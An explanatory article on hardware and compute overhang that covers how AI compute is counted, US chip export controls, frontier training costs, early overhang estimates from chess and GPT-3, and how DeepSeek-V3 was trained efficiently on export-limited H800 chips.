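# Hardware overhang, chip export limits and the computing power that frontier AI models need

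## What a hardware overhang is and how AI computing power is counted

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing hardware that is larger than current AI systems use and that developers could quickly switch to AI. Writers also call it a compute overhang, where "compute" means the computing power that goes into AI. The idea comes from forecasting. Progress can go no faster than chip factories, power supplies and budgets allow when every advance in AI needs new hardware. But if the hardware is already in data centres, a better program, more money or a change in the law could bring a sudden jump in progress.

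The subject also matters for US export controls, which limit the chips, memory and chipmaking tools that companies may sell to China and some other countries. The controls are based on the premise that Chinese developers cannot easily replace the chips they cannot buy. Developers might try to do so by using more of the weaker chips, joining chips together in better ways, or training models with methods that need less compute. How far this works depends partly on engineering and partly on the unit used to count computing power.

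### Meanings of the term

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page by a group that studies AI forecasting, describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software for them. If the first such program needs 1,000 chips and its owner can get a million, the owner can soon run a thousand copies. If the software instead comes before cheap hardware, the first powerful systems are expensive and stay rare. The early numerical estimates of an overhang drew on chess programs and on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

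A later meaning concerns training a model. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* suggests, as the best candidate for a standard definition, that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly enlarge the largest training runs. If such an overhang exists, a more capable model should appear soon after some developer decides to spend more. The size of the jump in capability depends on the ratio between the largest run anyone could attempt and the largest anyone has done, so the overhang shrinks as developers spend up to their limits.

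People who debate a halt to AI development also use "overhang" for chips that pile up while a law or an agreement limits training. On this view, progress slows during the pause and then jumps when it ends. The size of the jump would depend on whether factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods during the pause.

The forum post's main advice is to avoid the term or define it at every use. Its author had asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considers this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so a claim about hardware means nothing until one specifies how good the methods are. One commenter replied that it does make sense to ask a related question: how likely is it that researchers are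 one or a few easy insights away from building such an AI with far less compute than today's largest runs use? That is a fair point, but it makes the overhang a guess about undiscovered algorithms, which can't be counted.

The author also argued that forecasters should look at how much hardware a laboratory uses and could use, rather than at the world's supply. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The leading developers could therefore grow by buying or renting chips that others hold, but most of those chips are presumably in use, and their current users would want payment to give them up.

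### Training, inference and what a chip does

Training builds a model from data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages: pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns skills such as solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful assistant. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

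Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and the tokens are the word fragments in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 of 2024, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inference takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. (In models that use only part of their parameters for each token, one counts only that part.)

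A chip's arithmetic speed is the number of operations it can perform each second. A teraflop per second (TFLOPS) is 10¹² operations and a petaflop per second (PFLOPS) is 10¹⁵. Chips are faster with less precise numbers. They handle 8-bit numbers (the format FP8) faster than 16-bit ones (FP16 or BF16), and some recent chips handle 4-bit numbers (FP4) faster still. No chip reaches its theoretical speed for long. Its utilisation is the share of that speed that goes to useful work.

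Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that a chip can move to and from its memory each second. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor. Bandwidth matters most in inference, which has two steps, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and has to read the model's parameters again for every token, which often leaves the arithmetic units idle.

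Links between chips matter because a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, is too large for a single chip. Training one takes tens of thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. Designers join a limited number of chips with the fastest links available, so that the group, called a scale-up domain, works almost as one machine. According to Epoch AI, each chip in Nvidia's current 72-chip rack can send 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to the others in the rack, but only 100 GB/s to chips outside it. Programmers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack.

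### Counting in H100-equivalents

Adding up chips of different kinds requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), based on the H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. The Ascend 950DT, the strongest chip on the 2026 list of the Chinese company Huawei, reaches 1 PFLOPS at FP8:

1 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 0.5 H100e.

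A hundred thousand of them count as about 50,000 H100s. Some forecasters instead use a B300-equivalent, the same kind of unit based on a faster Nvidia chip.

The choice of number format can make an older chip count for more than its successor. Huawei's older Ascend 910C does not support FP8, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 speed by the H100's FP16 speed of 989 TFLOPS. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, worth 880,000 H100e. About 1.07 million of these are the newer 950s, at 0.5 H100e each, which leaves roughly 0.8 H100e for each of the 430,000 910Cs. The 910C counts for more mainly because its comparison uses a different format.

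A larger weakness is that the unit does not measure memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, reaches 296 TFLOPS at FP8, or 0.15 H100e. But it has 96 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s), while SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s for the H100.

In a simplified example, a chip running a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has to read all 70 GB for every step of decode. This takes the H100 about 21 milliseconds and the H20 about 17.5. The arithmetic for one user's token, 140 billion operations, takes the H100 less than 0.1 milliseconds and the H20 about 0.5. The H20 is therefore faster for a single user, at about 57 tokens per second against 48. Operators usually serve many users at once, because one reading of the parameters can produce a token for each of them. Each added user adds arithmetic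 but no extra reading of the parameters. On these figures, which leave out the memory that each conversation takes up, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. The H100 is far ahead in training and prefill, where arithmetic takes most of the time.

The same effect appears across the whole industry. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, uses an index that compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, applies that index and finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times, so a count in H100e would have missed much of the increase.

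The unit also leaves out software. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis measurement in which one type of Nvidia rack, answering each user at the same speed, produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one software framework and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so a count based on chip specifications probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. On the other hand, the count also leaves out price. Assuming $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, Epoch AI finds that the Nvidia chip provides about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

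The H20's lopsided design results from the export rules. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred unlicensed sales to China of chips that combined high arithmetic speed with links of 600 GB/s or more, including the H100 and the older A100. Nvidia then designed the H800 and A800, which had slower links. In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed criterion and set limits on arithmetic speed and on arithmetic speed per area of silicon, which restricted those two chips as well. Neither rule limited memory bandwidth, and Nvidia's next design for China was the H20. In December 2024 the department restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of more chipmaking tools, but Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM. Further decisions on particular chips followed in 2025 and 2026.

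### How much compute frontier training needs

Epoch AI estimates that the largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model was released in July 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of four to six). At that rate, the largest run of mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Grok 4's was still the largest known at that time. Either a developer has kept a larger run secret or the trend has slowed.

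New evidence points to a slowdown, at least for one leading developer. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said these included models that advanced the frontier, and he attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms. Most laboratories keep such figures secret for competitive reasons.

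The word "most" in McCandlish's statement allows for larger exceptions. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who writes there about the economics of large models, replied that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Nesov's working figures, which are an outsider's guesses, are 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a larger model planned for 2027. Together with McCandlish's statement, they suggest that about 10²⁶ FLOP is now enough for a model close to the frontier, and that the best models may take a few times more.

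A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a large but ordinary hardware project. An H100 working in a 16-bit format at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the run would take 70 million chip-hours, or about 32,500 H100s for three months. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $140 million. This roughly agrees with Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026. By those estimates, the most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as at the time of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Both figures cover only the run itself, not the experiments that precede it.

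Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost between 1% and 2% of that. Anthropic therefore seems to have a considerable overhang inside its own budget, in the sense that it could quickly enlarge its training runs. Doing so would take chips away from paying customers and from research, which is presumably why the company does not train everything ten times larger.

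The total stock of AI computing power has grown by an estimated 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The amount added each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the compute used in training runs grew fivefold a year, it would take up a rising share of this stock, so that growth could not continue indefinitely. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training times. It expects slower growth after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers do not add chips to compensate.

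### Three different gaps

Discussions of export controls often refer to "the gap" between the United States and China. The word covers three quantities.

**Chip quality** is how well one chip performs relative to another. The 950DT has half the FP8 speed of an H100, a chip four years older. Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 PFLOPS at FP4, 6.75 times the 950DT's 2 PFLOPS.

**Total compute** also depends on the number of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, with about a seventh of the speed per chip on average, giving it roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total output. The amount of compute a country has can differ from the amount it produces. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. Chinese companies can also rent chips in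 other countries, which a count by location assigns to those countries.

**Model capability** is how well finished models perform. People usually compare it by test scores and often express the difference in months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best model with downloadable weights scores about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Chinese developers make the strongest downloadable models.

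These quantities can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead in chip speed will grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027, but that its lead in total output will shrink from about 200 times in 2026 to 100 times in 2028 as Chinese memory factories expand. The output comparison counts only what Huawei could make with Chinese memory. The lag in capability may shrink even while both hardware gaps are wide, because developers with fewer chips can adopt published methods or train on the outputs of stronger models, which is called distillation.

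A rough calculation connects total compute with capability. Suppose that one side has 7.2 times the compute of the other, as the shares of 72% and 10% imply, that both devote the same fraction to training, and that training compute grows fivefold a year on both sides. The weaker side then reaches any given amount of compute

ln 7.2 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.2 years

after the stronger. Methods improve as well. Forecasters call this algorithmic progress, and call compute multiplied by its gains effective compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, and both sides have them, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the delay falls to about nine months. A sevenfold shortage of chips is therefore compatible with a lag of well under a year. If hardware growth slows while the ratio stays at 7.2, the same shortage produces a longer delay: with training compute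 growing 2.5 times a year and methods still improving threefold, it comes to about a year.

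## Early estimates of an overhang: chess programs, GPT-3 and running many copies of a model

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers on the risks of AI, described the idea of an overhang in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), before the language models to which people now apply it existed. Suppose computers keep getting cheaper for decades before anyone works out how to program general intelligence. By then, the world will have plenty of cheap computing power to run the program. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the program's owners could immediately spread it across this hardware, and AI workers might soon outnumber people.

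The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the term "hardware overhang" in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked how quickly a system might go from roughly human ability to something far greater. He modelled this speed as the effort put into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it. An overhang temporarily lowers the difficulty, because the owner can add hardware that already exists. The extra hardware could run one copy faster, which Bostrom called speed superintelligence, or many copies together, which he called collective superintelligence.

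The argument holds only if software is the last missing piece and arrives abruptly. If mediocre but useful systems come first, their owners will already be using much of the hardware. Three later posts on the forum LessWrong tried to estimate the size of the overhang.

### A modern chess program on old computers

Chess has exact ratings and a long record of programs and machines. In the August 2020 post *Measuring hardware overhang*, a user called hippke used that record to ask how much sooner a computer could have beaten the world champion with better software. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, using 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips.

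hippke tested Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess engines, in 10,000 games against slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older engines. To imitate a slower computer, hippke limited the number of positions the program could examine in each game. hippke then used old benchmarks to convert these limits into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and MIPS into the approximate year in which a desktop computer reached that speed. hippke estimated the error at about 20% for compute and up to two years for dates.

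On 2019 hardware, at about 100,000 MIPS, Stockfish 8 had an Elo rating of about 3,400. (On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76%.) Its rating fell to Kasparov's level of 2,850 only at 68 MIPS, close to the roughly 70 MIPS of a 1994 Intel 486 desktop processor. The program lost 550 points when its compute fell by a factor of about 1,500, or roughly 50 points for each halving. It would still have played at about 3,000 on a desktop from 1997, the year of the match, according to the follow-up post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. hippke estimated that the overhang, at its largest, was slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

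This is an overhang in AI Impacts' sense, because the hardware to run the program existed before the program did. The measurement excludes the compute needed to create the program. Stockfish's developers had tested their changes in enormous numbers of games on modern computers, which nobody could have done on a 486. The overhang could also be larger than measured, since a better program might need even less compute, although hippke expected diminishing returns and guessed that the gain would stay under a thousandfold.

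New programs may simply be better suited to new machines, and testing this requires running an old program on a modern computer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports that a search of a large rating list found no example of this. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), by Fichte and colleagues, had already tested old software on new computers and new software on old ones, using programs that solve logic problems. New software on twenty-year-old computers did slightly better than twenty-year-old software on new ones.

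Language models have since shown software gains at least as large. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level, although cheaper chips and thinner profit margins account for part of this. hippke also found a limit that matters more for today's systems. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on a neural network, needed about twice Stockfish's compute to reach a rating of 3,000 on old hardware, and some old machines could not run a large network. hippke concluded that if advanced AI needs a special type of chip or a lot of memory, older hardware does not count towards the overhang. The same reasoning applies to a large stock of weak chips today.

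### GPT-3 and the budgets of large firms

*Are we in an AI overhang?*, which Andy Jones posted in July 2020, argues that Google, Amazon or Microsoft could easily spend $1 billion on a larger GPT. Jones used an estimate that GPT-3 had cost $5 million in compute, with perhaps another $10 million in labour. The three companies were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, which Jones rounded to a combined $100 billion. Jones expected GPT-3 to set off projects 100 times larger within months.

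The conversion from dollars to compute starts with Nvidia's V100 chip, at $10,000 and 30 TFLOPS. A petaflop per second takes 33 of them. If the buyer writes off their price over one year, a day's work at that speed (a PFLOPS-day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations) costs about $1,000. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3,600 PFLOPS-days, so this price gives $3.6 million, close to the estimate of $5 million. A billion dollars buys a million PFLOPS-days:

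1,000,000 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 275 times GPT-3.

Jones also calculated a lower bound of $25 per PFLOPS-day from the price of gaming cards. At that price, a billion dollars would buy enough computing to train GPT-3 11,000 times, but Jones doubted that anyone could get that much computing out of the hardware. Jones concluded that existing budgets could support models 100 to 1,000 times larger.

This is an overhang in the training sense, since it compares the largest run so far with the largest that someone could pay for. The chips for that larger run were not already in stock. By Jones's figures, GPT-3's hardware was worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a single project 100 times larger would have taken a full quarter's output. Jones listed other possible obstacles, including connecting 500,000 chips instead of 500 and finding 10 trillion tokens of training text.

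The larger models took years to arrive. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or some 65 times that of GPT-3. Llama 3.1 reached 120 times GPT-3's compute in July 2024. It was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, so a shortage of text had not prevented training at that scale. Grok 4 reached about 1,600 times in July 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years and a thousandfold increase 4.3. Developers therefore used up the overhang at about the pace of the existing trend, with no visible jump.

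Jones conceded most of this early. Nine months after the post, no project was near 100 times the scale of GPT-3. Jones called the post "shrill" and wrote that the money was there but that persuading the people who controlled it was much harder than expected. Gwern, a writer on AI, had offered an explanation in the comments, which was that Google's two AI laboratories did not share OpenAI's belief that simply enlarging models would keep working. Two years later Gwern judged that both had moved a long way towards that view, so an overhang in budgets can evidently last for years if the people in charge do not believe that larger models will keep working.

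As of July 2026, no training run was publicly estimated to have cost $1 billion, which roughly fits the trend. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Total spending rose much further. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of released models. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Jones was right that firms could find billions for AI, but they spend only a small part of that money on a final training run.

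### A million copies on the training cluster

The third estimate returns to Muehlhauser and Salamon's question of how many copies the available hardware could run. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, considered the moment when a developer finishes training an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual work. The chips that trained it are then free to run it. As a model, devrandom took Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and the cluster of about 24,000 H100s on which Meta trained it. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens per second with this model. If each copy needs 40 tokens per second, the cluster can run

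(2,000 ÷ 40) × 24,000 = 1,200,000 copies.

devrandom assumed that an AGI would have similar ratios and argued that a million copies could amount to a collective superintelligence. Since the copies are identical, anything that one learns through further training can go to all of them.

The rules of thumb for counting operations, 6 per parameter and token in training and 2 in inference, show where the million comes from. If the chips are equally well used in both, the number of parameters cancels out:

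copies ≈ 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy).

With 15 trillion training tokens, a three-month run and 40 tokens per second, this gives about 145,000 copies. devrandom's figure is eight times higher, mainly because Meta's cluster was much larger than this model needed. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could have trained the model in about eight days, and Meta was also training a model with about 400 billion parameters. The number of copies rises with more training data and falls with a longer run on fewer chips.

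One reply to the post was that memory would run out before arithmetic capacity. Copies can share the model's parameters, but each needs its own KV cache, a record of the text it is working on. These caches take up a lot of memory even for Llama 3. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, and the parameters take up 70 GB at one byte each. That leaves 1.4 GB for each of 400 copies. At about 0.33 MB per token, each copy could hold about 4,300 tokens, or several pages of text. An agent working through a large document or codebase might need 100,000 tokens, which take up 33 GB. The server then has room for 17 such agents, and the whole cluster has room for about 50,000.

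Others doubted that the copies would achieve much more than many separate workers. One commenter judged that, with the methods of 2024, groups of GPT-4 instances were only slightly more capable than a single one. Another pointed out that the world already has eight billion people, so a million more minds would need some special advantage. devrandom answered that people are poorly organised and mostly busy keeping civilisation running, while the copies could all work on improving AI.

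Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, based newer estimates on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027. They calculated how many chips manufacturers could build with that memory and multiplied this by the number of agents each chip can serve. They estimated that the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents on the most capable current models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Running around the clock, the agents on the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. These figures cover three years of world production and assume that all of it runs agents, so they do not test the claim about a single training cluster. But they support devrandom's broader point that the hardware to run very large numbers of copies will exist.

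### Reasoning models and the demand for inference

devrandom's count is of copies running at once. The work they finish depends on how many tokens each task takes, and this has risen sharply since 2024. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September of that year, write out long intermediate steps before they answer. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on visual puzzles in December 2024, the model solved 75.7% at a lower setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. A cluster that can handle a million tasks at the lower setting can handle about 6,000 at the higher one.

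Agents add to the demand. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, while human users used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read, which has to stay in memory or go through the model again. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to serve them, and Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, describes a change from a surplus of computing power to a shortage.

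These developments weaken the case that a trained model would have idle chips waiting for it. A first AGI might need so much inference to reach its best performance that the training cluster could run only a few copies at that level. The cost of any fixed level of performance has fallen fast, which suggests that this limit would be temporary. The large population of copies would then arrive a year or two after the first system, leaving more time to react than devrandom's argument implies.

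### Altman's case for building early

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) that if developers build AGI sooner, there will be a smaller overhang of spare compute, so the step from the first AGI to much stronger systems will probably be slower. A slower transition would give people more time to solve safety problems and adapt.

A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand global chip production. In a response on LessWrong, *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Garrison Lovely argued that if spare compute is dangerous, it makes little sense to increase the supply so much.

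Altman's argument works best if the stock of chips grows at the same pace whatever happens in AI. That was a reasonable assumption when Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote, because other industries were paying for faster computers, but it no longer holds. Emberson found that the stock of AI compute grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, which would multiply it more than a hundredfold in four years, and the success of AI products pays for that growth. OpenAI is itself one of the largest users, with data centres that Epoch AI equates to about 1.7 million H100s.

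Altman could answer that chips in use are not spare. This is a fair defence if "overhang" refers to computing power for training, since a developer that already trains on all its chips cannot suddenly train on more. But it fails in Muehlhauser and Salamon's sense, because a data centre running one model can switch to a better one as soon as its operator loads the new parameters.

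## DeepSeek-V3: training a strong model on export-limited chips

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI laboratory owned by High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had already built its own data centres for trading. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that matched leading American models of mid-2024 on many tests. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had adapted to comply with the first US export rule. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the training methods and gives the number of chip-hours used, so outsiders can check how much the engineering achieved.

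### What the H800 kept and lost

The H800 has nearly the same design as the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, lists two reductions. The H800 has slower 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for language models, and NVLink, Nvidia's connection between the chips in one server, is cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800 has the same 80 GB of memory as the H100, and DeepSeek's utilisation figures imply the same 16-bit speed of 989 TFLOPS. It therefore counts as one H100-equivalent, a unit that ignores the speed of connections between chips.

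US officials had assumed that Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip for China, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. But Nvidia puts electrical fuses in its chips so that it can switch off defective parts. By blowing fuses on finished A100s, it slowed their links and turned them into A800s. The H800 required some minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not block the two chips until October 2023.

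The effect of slower links on training depends on how the chips divide the work. In one common arrangement, tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication and combine their partial results in every layer of the model. If the links are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Naveen Rao, who then ran the start-up MosaicML, estimated that the H800's links would slow a system by 10% to 30% and expected programmers to find ways around the slowdown.

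### How DeepSeek reduced the work

The largest saving came from a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Of its 61 layers, 58 each contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that processes every token. A router picks the eight highest-scoring experts for each token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token.

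If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while others sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek's engineers added a correction to each expert's score. After every training step, they lowered the correction slightly for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

A mixture of experts saves arithmetic but adds communication. The experts of one layer were spread across 64 chips in eight servers, so each token's data had to travel to its experts and back at each such layer. In practice, a chip could send about 160 GB/s to others in its server but at most 50 GB/s to other servers. The engineers therefore limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The data crossed the slower network once for each server, and NVLink then carried it to the right chips inside, so a token needed at most four crossings instead of as many as eight. This limit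 means the router cannot always choose the eight experts with the highest scores.

Even with this limit, communication took about as long as calculation, so chips that did one after the other would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek therefore used a schedule called DualPipe, which divides the layers among groups of chips, as on an assembly line, and feeds small batches of text in from both ends. While a chip calculates for one batch, it moves data for another. DualPipe required each chip to use 20 of its 132 processing units to manage traffic, and the system to keep two copies of the parameters. Zhao and colleagues measured that chips spent about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step waiting for the assembly line to fill or empty. The engineers also cut memory use enough to train without tensor parallelism, partly by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing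 them.

Most of the multiplications used 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so when many numbers share one scale, a single very large one can make the small ones round to zero. To limit this, the engineers gave each group of 128 intermediate values its own scale, and did the same for each 128-by-128 block of parameters. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused an error of almost 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 terms. The engineers therefore moved the running total to more precise registers after every 128 terms. They kept sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and routing, in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run. Sending data to the experts in 8 bits also halved that traffic.

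DeepSeek compressed the attention memory, or KV cache, as well. An ordinary design with DeepSeek-V3's 128 attention heads would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek-V3 stores a summary of 512 numbers and another 64 that encode position, and reconstructs the rest when needed. At two bytes per number, this gives

(512 + 64) × 61 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 70 KB per token,

while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters needs 516 KB. An agent working with 100,000 tokens of text takes up 7 GB instead of 52 GB. The benefit comes almost entirely when people use the model. It did little to shorten the training run.

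### Compute and utilisation

The standard rule for training compute gives

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours, or 9.59 billion chip-seconds. Each chip therefore performed about 343 trillion useful operations per second, which is 35% of its 16-bit limit. The rule leaves out some of the attention work. The engineers' own count of 250 billion operations per token raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and utilisation to 39%, which matches the 38.9% they measured on the cluster.

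Utilisation was lower, between 17% and 20%, when measured against the chip's 8-bit limit, which is twice the 16-bit limit. A good 16-bit run on H100s also reaches about 40% of the 16-bit limit, so the faster number format may have done little more than make up for the time lost to communication and waiting.

The reported chip-hours are consistent with the other published figures. The cluster processed 273 billion tokens a day, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 54 days, which on 2,048 chips comes to almost exactly 2.66 million hours. This consistency does not prove the figures true. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from 2026, multiplies DeepSeek's reported hours by 1.5 on the assumption that Chinese laboratories have reasons to understate their compute. If the hours were understated by that much but the token count was right, utilisation would have been only 23%, which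 contradicts the measured speed. An understated token count would be harder to detect, because outsiders can count the published model's parameters but not its training tokens.

By these figures, DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Before either model had further training, DeepSeek-V3 scored 61.6 on a set of competition mathematics problems against Llama's 49.0, and 65.2 on a programming test against Llama's 54.9. DeepSeek ran these tests itself. The finished chat model also beat Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics, but it solved fewer of a set of real software problems, 42% against Claude's 50.8%.

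### What the $5.6 million covered

The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, including 119,000 to extend the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and test runs. It did include the 5,000 post-training hours, although CSIS lists that stage among the omissions. But that stage used reasoning examples from an internal version of R1, another DeepSeek model, and the 5,000 hours are very unlikely to include the computing time spent developing R1.

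The company had far more hardware than this run used. CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate, based on anonymous sources, that it had 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s, in servers worth $1.63 billion. The published cost of the run is about 0.3% of that sum. Other versions of the estimate circulated at the time, including 50,000 H800s and 50,000 H100s.

If the SemiAnalysis figures are right, DeepSeek had a hardware overhang in the training sense, because its H100s and H800s together could have supported a run almost ten times larger if nobody had needed them for research or customers. Zhao and colleagues, who are engineers at the company, describe a tighter limit. They write that the network design could have joined 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number just above two thousand.

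### The dispute of January 2025

The public argument began a month after DeepSeek-V3 appeared, when DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 added training in step-by-step reasoning to V3. A week later, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day. Mok describes this fall in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* as part of one of the largest stock market drops in history. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed.

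Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress. On this account, the controls forced Chinese engineers to find efficient methods, which American engineers with plenty of chips have little reason to look for. Once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both the methods and the hardware.

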